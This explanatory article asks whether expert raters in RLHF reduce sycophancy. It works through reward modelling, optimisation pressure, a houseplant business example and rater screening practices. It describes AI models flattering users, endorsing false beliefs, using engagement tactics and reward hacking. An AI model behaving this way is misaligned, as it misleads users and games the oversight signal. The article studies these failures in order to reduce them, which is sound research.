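# Do expert raters steer AI systems away from pleasing but shallow answers?

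## How human ratings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training chat models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, on people's judgments of their answers. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions, shows raters some of its answers, and adjusts the model to produce more of what they preferred. The method exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so a program that can check a sum can't check whether advice is wise. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, describes the raters' choices as a proxy for something hard to define exactly.

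A known weakness of human ratings is that people sometimes choose an answer for its praise, agreement or confident prose when a plainer one would have served them better. One possible remedy is to use ratings from selected experts, such as clinicians or published writers, instead of the averaged approval of ordinary users. Several steps lie between a rater's choice and a model's behaviour, and expert ratings will help only if their benefit lasts through all of them.

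### From two answers to a reward

Suppose a user has a plan to sell houseplants by subscription for $20 a month, but the plants and postage cost $23. The user intends to quit their job on Friday and asks the model what is so good about the plan. The model writes two answers. Answer A praises the vision, calls the timing perfect and lists the plan's strengths under neat headings. Answer B acknowledges that people buy plants as gifts, but points out that every box loses $3 and advises the user to fix the price before quitting. A rater reads the two answers side by side and picks one.

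The two answers and the record of the choice form a preference pair. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer the winner, but developers usually keep only which answer won. Developers ask for comparisons because, as *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, these are often easier to collect and more reliable than absolute scores. But a comparison only shows which answer the rater preferred, so if both had missed the $3 loss, one would still have won. The record also leaves out the rater's reason, so choosing A for its headings produces the same data as choosing it for its flattery.

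The developer then trains a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual construction: take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts words, and put in its place one that outputs a score. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the raters' choices:

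P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Here P is the probability that a rater picks A over B, r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 for A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that only the difference counts, so adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. A high score therefore means that a rater is likely to pick the answer over the alternatives, not necessarily that the answer is good.

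Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose the rater picked the flattering answer, A, but the reward model scored B 1 point higher. The model gave the rater's choice a probability of 27%, so the penalty is 1.31. If training puts A 1 point ahead, the penalty drops to 0.31. Over many thousands of pairs, features that recur in the winning answers come to raise the score.

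The formula uses probabilities partly because raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same side 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small. As a rough guide, a rater with an 80% chance of picking a particular answer each time would make the same choice twice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). In the formula, that 80% chance corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4.

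In the last stage the chat model itself changes. Researchers call it the policy in this role. It writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The developer maximises

average reward - β × KL(policy, reference model)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as, and β sets the price of drifting. Some developers skip the separate reward model: direct preference optimisation, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, adjusts the policy straight from the preference pairs. The raters' leanings enter either way.

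Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong one in the model. If 60 raters in 100 prefer A to B, the gap between the fitted scores is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.405. Under the objective above, the best policy multiplies the original odds of A against B by exp(0.405/β). If β is 0.1, that factor is about 58, so a model that initially gave the two answers equally often would end up giving A, the answer that flatters the houseplant seller, about 98 times in 100.

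### Who does the judging

Almost anyone can be a rater, and the word "expert" covers several kinds of people. Lay raters have no professional training in the subject or long training in rating. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), for example, recruited a hundred university students to say which of two answers they would rather "like or endorse." Trained annotators have passed some screening and work from written instructions. Lambert says that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular language models. Domain experts have professional training in the subject. For the houseplant plan, that might mean an accountant or someone who has run a mail-order business.

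A rater can have subject expertise, such as an accountant's knowledge of margins, without experience in rating answers, or the reverse. The literature blurs this distinction. For example, *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chat models, calls the same two people both "expert annotators" and "trained annotators".

A laboratory's own model designers are another kind of expert. They know how models tend to misbehave, whether or not they know much about plants or medicine. They often try a model before release, as OpenAI's testers did with the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

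Users supply plentiful judgments without being hired as raters, by pressing thumbs-up, voting between two answers, and returning to the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in production, describes training models to predict thumbs-up and continued conversation. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where thanks and good wishes cluster, and the thumbs-up predictor favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The developers judged such predictors unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning and kept them as extra scores for ranking sampled answers.

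AI graders replace the human rater altogether. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes having Claude write two responses to an invented scenario while a separate copy of Claude grades how well they follow a document describing Claude's intended character. Human judgment then comes mainly from the people who write that document.

### Sycophancy and engagement

Anthropic defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a test with three necessary conditions: the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the answer moves towards it; and in doing so the answer loses some accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Answer A meets all three conditions. Even if every sentence in it is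 true, omitting the $3 loss is enough to meet the third.

Warranted agreement doesn't meet the last condition. If the boxes had cost $12 to fill and post, telling the user that each sale leaves a healthy margin would have been accurate praise. Warmth alone doesn't count either, so answer B could open with congratulations as long as it made the loss clear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy similarly, as validation where the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Raters who always preferred disagreement would be no improvement, so a study has to separate flattery from correct agreement. Counting how often raters prefer agreeable answers combines the two.

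Sycophancy still has no settled definition. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) reviewed the existing measures and found that none explicitly assessed how people perceive the supposedly sycophantic behaviour. Li and colleagues have so far piloted their own test on 48 items.

Engagement-driven output is an answer shaped to win approval or continued use, whatever its value to the user. Some of it doesn't involve agreeing with the user. The grading instructions in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) list cliffhangers, threads left open to bring the user back, and guilt about the user's absence. Graders are told to count a tactic only when it goes beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising for user benefit over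 revenue or time on site that doesn't benefit the user. These documents state intentions and aren't evidence of what any particular reward signal favours.

Flattery and engagement overlap. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that an objective built solely on user agreement achieved 95% of the gain in predicted retention achieved by a broad mix of signals. Because a model predicted retention, the experiment doesn't show whether real users would have returned. It does suggest that a developer who optimises for return visits may get sycophancy without intending to.

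### Three claims that need separate evidence

The case for expert ratings depends on three claims. Experts give pleasing but weak answers lower scores than other raters do. A reward model trained on the experts' choices learns that difference. A policy trained against that reward model then behaves better with users. Each of the first two claims could be true while the next is false.

In *What Users Cannot See*, a majority vote of lay raters caught only 60% of the instances of endorsement that both trained annotators had marked. This is limited evidence of how raters score answers, because spotting endorsement is different from marking an answer down for it. The annotators' labels also served as the answer key, so the comparison could not have shown that lay raters were more perceptive.

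A reward model can learn the wrong lesson even from perfect expert choices. Suppose an accountant prefers the critical answer across thousands of weak plans, and the critical answers also contain more figures and open less warmly. A reward model could reproduce the accountant's choices by rewarding figures and punishing warmth, without detecting whether the criticism is sound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the source of the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn. That doesn't guarantee the model will learn them. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, describes how the policy then optimises for the accidental feature and never learns the intended behaviour, which is known as reward hacking. A fair test would include sound plans as well as weak ones and check that praise scores well when the plan deserves it.

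In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". Developers train the reward model to predict choices, but they care about how the policy behaves afterwards. Outsiders can rarely check how the reward model's accuracy relates to the policy's behaviour because companies keep their data private, and insiders have trouble too. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of conversations in which people sought guidance on relationships. It built training scenarios around the problem and then found that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the previous model's rate. An AI did the grading in that training, so the result doesn't test the effect of human experts. The company also says it cannot tell how much the new data contributed, because many things change between one model and the next. To isolate the effect of the raters, a researcher needs two policies that differ only in whose judgments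 trained them.

### Expertise mixed with position

Most comparisons of experts with users don't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of having a personal stake. The houseplant seller reading answer A has put months of work into the plan and is hoping for good news. The accountant is reading an answer addressed to a stranger, with paid time to check the sums and instructions that probably ask about soundness. If the accountant prefers B and the seller prefers A, expertise may explain the difference, but so may the seller's stake in the plan. A bystander with no training in accounting might well prefer B too.

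Widely used datasets differ in whether the raters are the people who made the requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues contrast Chatbot Arena, where users vote between responses, with Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection, where crowdworkers chose as if they had written the requests themselves. They conclude that a measured preference depends on who is asked, which examples they see and what they are told to judge. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) reports separate ratings from people who had held a conversation and from outsiders who were told to judge as if they were the users.

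Instructions can completely override a rater's knowledge. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) told six annotators that correctness was not the criterion and asked which answer better served a described persona. Under that rule, an accountant could reasonably choose the more encouraging answer for a persona who wants encouragement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists time pressure among the conditions that shape preference labels, and warns that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. There is less evidence about pay. Lambert asks whether workplace judgments carry over to end users and whether paid and volunteer raters differ, but leaves both questions open.

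An outside rater can also lack relevant facts. The seller may know that a supplier has promised a discount from next month. If the prompt doesn't mention it, a rater who marks down the encouraging answer would be penalising a fair reading of the plan.

A cleaner design would have accountants and lay people rate answers about their own plans and about strangers' plans, with the same instructions, time and pay. Lambert relays a related question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. If most of the gap between experts and users comes from whether they are rating answers to their own questions, a developer could get much of the benefit by having any careful stranger rate the answers, which costs far less than hiring a panel of clinicians.

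## What theory predicts about averaging, expertise and optimisation

One rater's choice is unreliable, so developers collect many choices and train the reward model on all of them. Pooling these choices removes some errors but not others, so the case for experts depends largely on whether a taste for flattery is an error that pooling removes.

### Random error and shared bias

A rater may misread a sentence, lose concentration or click the wrong button. Slips like these favour the flattering answer about as often as the correct one, so they cancel out over many votes. If the votes are independent, the typical error in an answer's measured share of the votes falls with the square root of their number, from about 5 percentage points with 100 votes to half a point with 10,000.

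A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. If 57% of the people a developer might hire would choose a flattering answer over a correct one, 10,000 votes will measure that 57% more precisely, and the flattering answer will win. More votes even do slight harm, because the correct answer would win a majority by luck roughly one time in 15 with 100 votes, but practically never with 10,000.

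Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a formula for this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a condition affects a fraction f of raters' judgments and shifts their probability of choosing one answer by δ in those judgments, the pooled probability shifts by f × δ, however many raters take part. For example, a condition that affects 20% of judgments and shifts each by 15 percentage points moves the pooled probability by 3 points. They hypothesise that stress from distressing or exhausting annotation work has this effect, but have no direct evidence that it has affected any model. The formula applies equally to raters' preference for answers that agree with them.

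Raters who share an employer and a set of instructions may also make correlated errors, so a dataset can contain less information than its size suggests. If raters are in groups of n and their errors have correlation ρ within each group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n - 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, since researchers haven't measured the correlation directly among RLHF raters. Correlated errors make the estimate less certain but don't change the average shift.

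### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that in the earlier houseplant example the correct answer leads the flattering one by 1.0 on quality, measured in log-odds, the scale on which the Bradley-Terry formula compares scores. Raters who cared only about quality would choose the correct answer 73% of the time. Now suppose that agreeing with the seller adds 1.5 to the flattering answer's score among lay raters and 0.5 among experts.

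The correct answer's net lead is 1.0 - 1.5 = -0.5 among lay raters and 1.0 - 0.5 = +0.5 among experts, so lay raters choose it 38% of the time and experts 62%. If lay raters cast 80% of the votes and experts 20%, the correct answer gets about 43% of the total, and a reward model fitted to those votes scores it about 0.30 below the flattering answer.

The next step starts with a policy that gives both answers equally often and multiplies each answer's probability by exp(5 × reward). This corresponds to a training objective that penalises drift from the starting policy with a weight of 0.2.

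| Who rates | Votes for the correct answer | Its reward lead | How often the trained policy gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters only | 38% | -0.50 | 8% |
| 80% lay, 20% expert | 43% | -0.30 | 19% |
| Experts, bonus 0.5 | 62% | +0.50 | 92% |
| Experts, bonus 1.2 | 45% | -0.20 | 27% |

The mixed pool and the experts with a bonus of 0.5 differ by about 20 points in their votes, but the policies trained on those votes differ by more than 70 points. Adding a few experts to a large lay pool has little effect. Experts and lay raters here lean equally far in opposite directions, so experts would have to cast more than half of the votes to change which answer wins.

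The last row of the table shows how the experts' advantage can disappear. Experts would split evenly at a bonus of 1.0, and above that they too prefer flattery. With a bonus of 1.2, they are still less biased than the lay raters, but a policy trained on their ratings flatters the seller 73% of the time, or 88% if the multiplier is doubled to 10. Experts' bias therefore has to be smaller than the quality difference they are judging, not just smaller than the public's bias. If the correct answer leads by only 0.3, even a bonus of 0.5 is too large.

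Expertise could also affect the quality lead. An accountant who notices the $3 loss sees a big difference between the answers, while a lay rater who overlooks it may see none. The example gives both groups the same lead, so the gap between them comes entirely from their different tastes for agreement. If real lay raters mostly miss the facts, a developer could show them the calculations instead of hiring accountants. That wouldn't help with raters who see the loss and still prefer the praise.

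### How optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and define a policy's sycophancy as the average probability that it endorses the belief. The definition is narrower than many others, since it leaves out excessive praise that involves no false claim. Their main theorem gives the change in sycophancy on a single prompt:

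change = Cov(A, exp(k × r)) / Z

Here A is 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, r is the reward, and k is the optimisation pressure, which was 5 in the worked example. Z, the average of exp(k × r), keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. The covariance is taken over answers from the starting model. Optimisation raises sycophancy exactly when the endorsing answers have a higher average weight, exp(k × r), than the others.

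The size of the change also depends on the starting model. Under the pooled reward in the worked example, flattery rises from 50% to 81%. If the starting model had flattered the seller only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised that to about 4%. If it had never endorsed the false belief, optimisation would have left the rate at zero.

Under weak pressure, the condition for sycophancy to rise is that endorsing answers earn a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues trace that gap to the raters' preferences. They pair each endorsing answer with each correction, convert the raters' preference for the endorsing answer into log-odds, and average over the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly, this average equals the gap in reward. If the fit is only approximate, the gap is still positive whenever the average exceeds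 a bound set by the fitting error.

Average log-odds and a count of votes can favour different answers. Suppose nine in ten of a model's flattering answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Flattery wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are about -0.09, so very weak optimisation makes it slightly rarer. Stronger optimisation makes flattery more common, because it removes the absurd answers and increases the share of plausible ones. With k at 5, flattery rises from 50% to about 87% of answers. Shapira and colleagues construct cases in which a large majority favours agreement but the reward gap is negative, and cases in which the direction of change reverses as optimisation pressure grows. An auditor who checks only the win rate, or only the average score, could therefore predict the wrong direction.

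They suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A supportive answer may feel better, even to a rater who doesn't share the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same misconception, and so prefer the answer that confirms it. Expertise should help with the second, because an accountant is less likely than a seller to believe that a loss-making box makes money. It's less clear that expertise would help with the first. They also conjecture, but don't test, that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since that person is most likely to share its mistake.

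Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops optimisation from raising sycophancy above its starting level, and prove that the resulting policy is the one meeting this condition that stays closest to what uncorrected training would have produced. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.30 and the policy goes back to giving each answer half the time. That is well above 19% correct answers but far below the 92% that the experts' reward achieves, because the penalty only cancels the harm done by training and doesn't supply the judgment missing from the ratings.

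The penalty also requires a detector that recognises both explicit and implied agreement, and a way to tell when the user's belief is false. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, optimisation can exploit them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models often rely on several correlated superficial features, so correcting one can redirect optimisation towards the others. A policy that loses reward for agreeing might instead produce longer answers or adopt a more soothing tone.

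Shapira and colleagues ran two tests of the amplification mechanism. They used factual questions in which the user had either added a wrong guess or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30-40% of prompts, and this share was similar across three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. Corrections therefore scored higher on most prompts, which is better than a uniform preference for flattery would predict.

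The second test sampled N answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward, so a larger N meant stronger optimisation. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward had favoured endorsement and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

These results support the step from reward to behaviour, with some reservations. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two kinds of answer, so part of the gap in scores may reflect an encouraging style. They also didn't control for length or sentiment. The theorems assume unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any scoring, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Because the researchers didn't compare groups of raters, the tests provide no evidence on whether experts have a smaller bias.

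### When the reward model lacks the rater's identity

A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answers, but not the rater's identity. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

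With unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs of answers, a standard reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that training the policy then shifts probability towards answers with higher Borda counts.

With two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. With three or more, it can overrule the majority, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out. For example, three experts and two lay raters might judge a candid answer, a flattering one and a gushing one. The experts rank them in that order. The lay raters put the flattering answer first, the gushing one second and the candid one last. The candid answer beats each rival by three votes to two, so its Borda count is 0.6. The flattering answer loses to the candid one but beats the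 gushing one unanimously, so its count is 0.7 and it gets the highest reward. The experts are in the majority but lose because the comparison includes a third, even worse answer, so the choice of answers to compare can matter as much as the choice of raters.

Votes also don't measure how much is at stake. If an expert knows that an answer would put a patient in hospital, their vote against it counts no more than the vote of a lay rater who slightly prefers its tone. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) constructs an example with three strategies in which the compromise has the highest total utility, but RLHF picks another strategy because that one has a higher Borda count. As an ad hoc fix, the paper suggests telling raters to reward features that go with good outcomes, but someone must already know what those features are.

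Pooling isn't always so harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a standard reward model ranks answers by their average utility to the raters if the variation caused by hidden context is random and has the same distribution for every answer. Raters' ordinary mistakes could meet that condition. But average utility includes the raters' taste for flattery, so even a perfect average wouldn't fix the worked example, where the raters' bias is the problem whatever the voting rule. Averaging the two groups' log-odds directly, instead of their votes, gives 0.8 × (-0.5) + 0.2 × 0.5 = -0.30, the same to two decimal places as the pooled reward.

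*PEBS* (2026) notes that naive pooling fits an average rater who matches no actual person. In the worked example, the 43% describes neither the lay raters nor the experts. A developer who has thrown away the raters' identities can't easily recover the groups. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. It is much simpler to record from the start which votes came from experts.

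As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. The range is wide when raters disagree. They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and withheld from the model which criterion each rater had used. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's range reduced this to 13%, but also lowered accuracy at judging helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

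The same caution could be useful where experts and lay raters disagree, since the disagreement would lower a flattering answer's score. It would also lower the score of a correct answer that lay raters dislike. If the experts share the public's bias, there is no disagreement and the flattering answer keeps its high score.

### Competence that varies by topic

An accountant may judge a business plan reliably but a plant-watering schedule poorly. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) adds this variation to the Bradley-Terry formula by multiplying the gap between the two answers' scores by the rater's competence on that comparison. A rater with a competence of 0 is equally likely to choose either answer, and higher values make the rater more likely to choose the better one. The learning algorithm isn't given the raters' competence, so it has to select both which comparisons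 to request and which rater to ask.

They simulated this with four artificial teachers, each competent in a different region of a control task. The learner balanced a pole on a cart in one task and made a simulated figure walk in the other. Asking the most competent teacher each time, instead of a random one, raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on pole balancing and from 259 to 890 on walking. Each average covers five runs, and the pole-balancing results varied widely, with standard deviations above 330. Some comparisons spanned different teachers' specialities, so no teacher was well suited to judge them. To avoid this, the researchers requested comparisons of more similar behaviour. That raised the walking reward to 950, but it lowered the pole-balancing reward to 580 unless they also favoured informative comparisons.

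The simulation gave the selection rule each teacher's true competence, which no developer knows. The authors acknowledge this, and that they used simple tasks and no human raters. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) extended the framework to teachers who also differ in cost, so that an algorithm can decide when an expensive opinion is worth paying for.

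A more serious limit for the question of flattery is that competence in this model affects only how random a rater's choices are. An unbiased rater with a competence of 0.5 would choose the correct answer in the worked example 62% of the time, the same as the experts with their bonus of 0.5. As competence falls to zero, that rate approaches 50%, so no positive competence can produce the lay raters' 38%. The model therefore predicts a benefit from experts who make fewer random mistakes, but it doesn't address whether experts are less swayed by flattery.

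Later work estimates raters' competence from the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) lets competence vary with context and learns it together with the reward. This avoids a limitation that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* identifies in models that give each rater one fixed competence score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that raters' inconsistency depended on the combination of person and subject, and that demographic, psychological and behavioural traits didn't predict it. Developers who screen for generally reliable raters may therefore be looking for a trait that doesn't exist, although professional training in the subject could still be a better guide than the traits the study examined.

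Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards and raters' competence together, without using questions whose answers are known in advance. Their competence score runs from -1 to 1, and a negative score means the rater tends to choose the worse item. On a dataset in which 4,091 workers judged which of two faces was older, the method ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.0% for the plain Bradley-Terry model. But when the researchers added artificial spammers, up to 44% of the pool, the plain model's ranking deteriorated substantially, and the methods that estimated competence held up best.

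Such a method could wrongly reward flattery. Given only comparisons like the one in the worked example, it could score the correct answer higher and treat the lay raters as adversaries, or score the flattering answer higher and treat the experts as adversaries. Both fit the votes equally well, because reversing every reward and every competence leaves the predictions unchanged. The votes alone can't show which is right, and the natural assumption that most raters are competent would favour the lay raters. In practice, other comparisons on which both groups agree would soften this result. But a method that identifies bad raters by their disagreement with the consensus is poorly suited to a case where the consensus is wrong.

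Other models do include a term for bias. Shejole and colleagues describe two: FactorBT, which accounts for irrelevant features such as an item's position on the screen, and BARP, which includes a bonus that each rater gives to a particular group of items. If the group is "answers that agree with the user", BARP has the same structure as the worked example. However, someone still has to label which answers agree, and BARP can't detect a bonus that every rater gives equally, because raising the score of each agreeing answer by the same amount would fit the votes just as well.

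### The unknown size of each group's bias

That last difficulty applies to any attempt to measure bias from votes alone. In the worked example, a researcher would observe two numbers: the correct answer's net lead of -0.5 among lay raters and +0.5 among experts. Each is the quality lead minus that group's bonus, so there are two equations and three unknowns. A quality lead of 1.0 fits if the bonuses are 1.5 for lay raters and 0.5 for experts. A quality lead of zero also fits, if lay raters like agreement by 0.5 and experts dislike it by the same amount. The supposedly flattering answer could even be better by 0.5, with unbiased lay raters and experts who mark agreement down by 1.0. More raters would make the two observed numbers more precise, but the researcher still couldn't tell which of these explanations is right.

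Votes can therefore show that experts lean less towards agreement than lay raters do, but not that the experts are right. Testing that requires a measure of quality that comes from neither group, such as a later outcome or a calculation anyone can check. The houseplant seller's loss is easy to verify, but the bias measured on questions like that may differ from the bias on advice about grief or the quality of a short story, where there is often no independent answer to check against.

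## How raters are selected, trained and weighted

Developers who hire raters usually compare a candidate's choices with those of their own researchers, with a prepared answer key or with the choices of other raters, because they rarely have an independent measure of quality to test candidates against. A candidate who prefers flattery can still do well on all three comparisons.

### Screening candidates

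OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented early case. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text.

Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings, and a writing score of 6, but these were soft cutoffs, and they made the final choice subjectively.

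Three of the four criteria therefore measured how well a candidate's judgment matched or pleased the researchers. That is a sensible way to find people who will apply a policy as the researchers intend, but it can't identify a candidate who is right where they are wrong. None of the criteria tested subject knowledge or susceptibility to flattery.

The screened raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group hired from the same vendors without the test. Higher agreement doesn't make the unscreened group better, because raters who all like the same pleasing answers would also agree with one another.

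### Guidelines and practice

Raters use written guidelines to judge which answer is better. When the InstructGPT raters produced training data, their instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues reversed the order for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater who followed the training instructions could therefore have chosen an answer that raters would have marked down under the evaluation instructions.

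The evaluation instructions covered one case close to sycophancy, in which a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail and the answer should reject the premise. But raters were also instructed to favour a much more helpful answer that was only slightly less truthful, unless the stakes were high.

The chip company NVIDIA has published several sets of human ratings, called HelpSteer, along with its guidelines for raters. The guidelines in Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), *HelpSteer3-Preference*, let raters tick a box when an answer should have addressed a false premise or mistake in the prompt, but only if the omission makes the answer confusing or misleading. Raters must also skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The houseplant seller's question might therefore never be rated, and the data offer little evidence of how experts judge advice in those fields.

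Many rater guidelines may not mention flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes sycophancy as a human tendency that developers often don't think to include in the criteria they give raters.

Writing guidelines also takes practice, because criteria such as "clear" and "accurate" can conflict. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, did many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early raters before drafting instructions for a larger group.

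New raters completed a paid training round on a shared set of summaries. Immediately after making some of the comparisons, they saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. They could then raise difficult cases in a chat room, during office hours or on occasional video calls.

Stiennon and colleagues also had raters write down what each summary seemed to say before reading the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might have missed. A similar exercise could help with flattery. For example, a rater could work out whether the houseplant plan makes money before reading either answer.

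Other projects have used tests and peer review. Raters for NVIDIA's first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. If each response were simply right or wrong, a candidate with a long-run accuracy of 75% would typically score between 68% and 82%, so a test of that length can screen out poor candidates but can't rank good ones precisely. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), a second rater often commented in detail on the first rater's work, and the first could respond.

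Commercial contracts include a similar period of adjustment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* outlines a six-week contract worth about $500,000. The first weeks are mostly for calibration, and the developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. The developer hopes to see the model improving by the fourth or fifth week.

Training may also influence how strongly raters state their preferences. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's raters mostly gave clear preferences, while raters from another vendor, Translated, more often called the two answers nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgments. They also note that Translated's raters may have had easier prompts, on which the answers differed less.

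### Gold questions and agreement checks

A gold question is an item for which the developer already has an accepted answer. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI mixed gold questions into freelancers' ordinary work and used the results to estimate its confidence in each freelancer. The freelancers could not tell gold questions from real items at first, but the two became distinguishable as training changed the model's writing.

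These checks didn't bring the freelancers' judgments close to the researchers'. A freelancer and a researcher chose the same text only 38% of the time on the Reddit summaries and 44% of the time on a sentiment task. Chance agreement was below 50% because raters were choosing among several texts. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the project's raters judged its summaries to be good, but its researchers judged them to be fairly poor. The raters had preferred summaries that copied text from the source.

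Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters more closely and achieved much higher agreement. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). By this measure, a trained rater could stand in for a researcher about as well as another researcher could.

However, the researchers who set the standard agreed with each other 73% of the time, so the standard itself was uncertain. When they discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discussion may have helped them notice mistakes, or it may have led them to a shared convention, and the agreement rate doesn't establish which. A rater who matches the researchers has therefore learned their standard, whether or not it is correct.

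The researchers kept checking raters' work after training. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, although most comparisons went to only one rater. Most batches also included comparisons between summaries from the same two sources to check whether raters' standards were drifting, and the researchers found little change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends similar calibration tasks and periodic audits. It also lists expert labels as a remedy where a fluent answer may be wrong, but it doesn't test whether any of these measures work.

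A developer could write gold questions specifically about flattery, such as the houseplant pair alongside a profitable plan that deserves praise.

### Several ratings and the removal of outliers

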